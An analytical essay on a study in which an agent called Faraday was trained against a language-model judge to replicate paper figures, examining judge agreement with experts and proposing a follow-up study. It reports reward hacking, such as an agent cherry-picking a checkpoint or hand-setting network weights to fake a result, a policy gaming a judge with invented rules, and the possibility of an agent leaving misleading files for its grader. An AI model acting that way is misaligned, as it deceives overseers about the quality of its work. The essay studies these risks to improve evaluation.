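The result doesn't show that Faraday is better on average. Suppose two agents, A and B, are equally good overall but vary from task to task, and the judge's score differences have a correlation of 0.6 with the true differences. When the judge scores one agent more than one standard deviation higher, that agent is truly better about 86% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at the pairs where A scored that much higher would therefore find a large preference for A, although the agents are equal. Inherent acknowledges that it would need a larger study on randomly chosen tasks to measure the average preference.

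The study's comparisons also differ from those made in training. The experts compared Faraday with other agents, but GRPO compares eight of Faraday's own rollouts. A judge might correctly rate Faraday's approach above Codex's and still be poor at ranking eight similar attempts by Faraday.

The claim that Faraday is better on average therefore still depends on the judge. By the judge's scores, Faraday outperformed both rivals on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its lead came from experimental depth, support for the paper's claim and similarity to the original figure. It roughly matched Claude on following the paper's method and on scientific integrity.

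For four of the papers, Inherent also asked authors to comment on Faraday's version of one of their figures. They praised some implementations and criticised others, and one said the chosen problem was "probably too easy". These comments are useful because the authors know the experiments well, but they include no comparison between Faraday and the other agents.

### Whether judging in hindsight resists reward hacking

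Inherent suggests that this kind of training may give agents less incentive for reward hacking, because a judge that reads the whole rollout afterwards can respond to whatever the agent did. Inherent describes such a judge as a moving target, unlike a programmed test, which has to be specified in advance.

One task required a trained LSTM to produce a regular rectangular wave, and the first training attempts failed. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the wave through its starting values and extra training objectives, then picked a checkpoint that showed the desired result. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Both results could pass a test of the final curve alone, but a judge with the transcript can tell them apart. Inherent took this example from the rollouts with the largest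 score differences, so it isn't necessarily typical.

Changing only the instructions also failed to raise Codex's scores much. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's prompt using earlier rollouts and the judge's feedback on them. The final prompt was full of advice about scoring, including a warning that a number contradicting the files "halves the write-up score", but knowing what the judge rewarded was not enough for a quick gain. However, reinforcement learning can find strategies that nobody would think to put in a prompt, and Faraday's training involved far more attempts.

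Describing the judge as a moving target is less convincing. Inherent's list of changes during training includes a better coding tool, longer time limits and more judge scores per rollout, but no new rubrics or judge model. Two runs of the judge also ranked the same rollouts similarly. The reward was therefore close to a fixed function of the rollout plus some noise, and the policy had about 218 attempts per task to learn what raised it. Liu and colleagues' judge also read each answer after it was written, yet a policy learned to get top marks from it with invented rules.

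If the rubric changed in response to the policy, the policy would be training against a less fixed target. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes an optional procedure that generates a new rubric from recent high- and low-scoring rollouts and replaces the old one only if the new one passes validation. The main version of the system does not use this procedure.

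The evidence available to the judge is a better reason to expect resistance. An agent can easily write a false sentence in its report, but producing a false result consistent with the code, the transcript and a rerun is much harder. This protection works only if the judge examines the evidence and the agent cannot alter it. At evaluation time, Inherent runs the judge inside the container where the agent worked. An agent could in principle leave modified software or misleading files there, although there is no sign that Faraday did.

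The judge also has to rely on the process because the agent knows what result it is supposed to find. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with rubrics for research plans. In existing datasets, 12% to 34% of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could earn credit by paraphrasing the question. They reduced this share to 3.7% by writing the questions and the criteria from different parts of each paper. Replica can't fully use that solution because the agent needs most of the paper to repeat the experiment. The text usually describes the expected trend, so a matching curve is weak evidence unless the judge checks how the agent produced it.

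Inherent itself leaves open whether training on such tasks can reduce reward hacking at scale.

### Larger experiments, altered claims and a shared model

Inherent also used the rubric judge in settings where nobody had compared its scores with those of human raters. One test covered eight figures and allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs, enough to repeat the experiments at full size. Faraday scored higher than Claude on five of the eight, with one rollout per agent on each task, which could easily happen if the two agents were equally good. A longer run also gives the judge more code and logs to read, so it could miss faults that it would find in a one-hour attempt.

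In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 altered ten papers. It wrote two variants of a figure from each, one with different data and one with a different claim, usually the reverse of the original, and rewrote the paper's text and the target figure to match. Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the 20 variants, but Inherent warns that it never validated the judge on tasks like these.

A high score is harder to interpret when the altered paper reverses the original claim. One altered paper claims that the bias-correction step in Adam, a standard training algorithm, is unnecessary, whereas the original found that leaving it out makes training unstable in some settings. An honestly run experiment may well contradict the altered paper. A high score could therefore mean that the agent reported the contradiction, which some of Inherent's rubrics reward, or that it searched for settings in which the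 false claim appears true. For these tasks, experts should check whether each agent's figure follows the invented result or the real one. This would show whether the judge rewards agents for honestly reporting a failed replication, which is hard to test with papers whose claims are correct.

From step 383, Faraday delegated its programming to Codex running GPT-5.5, the same model that graded the result. If GPT-5.5 makes a subtle programming error because it misinterprets a method, it may misinterpret the method again when it grades the code, so more careful grading wouldn't necessarily catch the error.

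Simple bias in the judge toward its own work can't explain the main result, because Codex working alone used the same model and scored lower than Faraday. Claude was the strongest rival, which suggests that any such bias was small. The experts' preference for Faraday was slightly weaker against Claude than against Codex. This would happen if the judge underrated Claude, but the difference is only three rankings. A judge from another company could rescore the saved rollouts at little extra cost, and experts could then examine the cases where the two judges disagreed.

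In this kind of training, the policy and its judge are often the same model. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies to write research plans, and used a frozen copy of each policy's model as the judge. They checked the judges' reliability by comparing several models' verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with a much larger one on nearly 80% of verdicts, though this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

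Evidence from research writing suggests that models share preferences that experts lack. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), standard language-model judges preferred sections written by models to the human originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. After the researchers adjusted the rubrics using a training set of expert-written sections, the judge scored the human versions higher on new papers. Inherent could similarly adjust its rubrics to match expert rankings of replications. It would need to test them on new tasks and against new raters, because adjusted rubrics can reward a superficial sign of expert work instead of its quality.

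### Measuring agreement at several checkpoints

No independent group seems to have repeated Inherent's experiment so far, and the published results don't show whether agreement with experts fell as training progressed. Each ranking in the first study included one rollout from each of four periods (steps 143–192, 291–340, 438–487 and 586–635), so Inherent could report how often people ranked later rollouts above earlier ones, but it hasn't published that figure.

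Even that breakdown would leave two problems. Each ranking has only one rollout per period, so it contains no pairs from the same stage of training, which are needed to measure agreement at that stage. The conditions also changed, from 30 minutes and a weaker coding model, GPT-5.4 mini, in the first two periods to an hour and GPT-5.5 in the last two. Experts might prefer the later rollouts only because Faraday had more time and a better coding model.

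A new test should generate eight rollouts per task from each of several saved checkpoints, including the untrained model, on both training and held-out tasks. The coding model, time limit and hardware should be the same for every rollout. Experts would then compare three kinds of pairs without seeing the scores or knowing which checkpoint produced which rollout.

| Pair shown to experts | What it measures |
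|---|---|
| Two random rollouts from the same checkpoint | Ordinary agreement with the judge |
| The highest-scoring of eight rollouts and a random one of the other seven | Whether the judge's top choice is really better |
| Random rollouts from an early and a late checkpoint | Whether training improved the work |

Comparing checkpoints is necessary because agreement can fall even when training improves the work, as in the earlier pass/fail example. If the judge's average score keeps rising while experts start to prefer the earlier checkpoint, the policy is overoptimised. The pairs with a top-scoring rollout may show this sooner, because a rare flaw that leads the judge to score work too highly will appear there first.

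The experts need to inspect the code and logs, since convincing work can mislead people too. The researchers could add faults to some rollouts, for example by replacing a measured result with a hard-coded number. Because they know the correct verdict on those rollouts, they could see whether the experts and the judge miss the same faults. Two experts should also rate some of the same pairs, so that the researchers can compare a fall in agreement with the judge with any fall in agreement between people.

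The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the effect. The table assumes independent pairs, a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

| Effect to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Experts side with one judge on 63% of disputed pairs instead of 50% | 114 in total |
| Agreement falls from 70% to 60% between two checkpoints | 356 per checkpoint |
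| The same fall, with three later checkpoints each compared with the first | about 475 per checkpoint |
| Agreement falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints | about 1,530 per checkpoint |

The third row uses a stricter significance level to correct for three comparisons. The last row may be the most realistic for difficult tasks, because a tau of 0.19 corresponds to agreement on only about 60% of pairs. Using the majority verdict of three experts on each pair would reduce random error in the human labels but triple the work per pair.

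The independence of the comparisons matters as much as their number. One ranking of six rollouts contains 15 pairs, but a rater who dislikes one rollout will place it low in all five pairs that include it. It would be better to show each pair to one expert, use different rollouts for every pair and spread the pairs over as many tasks as possible. Some of the 310 tasks would still have to appear more than once, so the analysis should allow for differences between tasks and between raters.

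The smallest useful version would cover only the first and last checkpoints. Experts would compare 356 random pairs and 356 pairs containing a top-scoring rollout at each checkpoint, for a total of 1,424 comparisons. At half an hour per pair, this would take 712 hours, not counting the comparisons between checkpoints and the repeated ratings.
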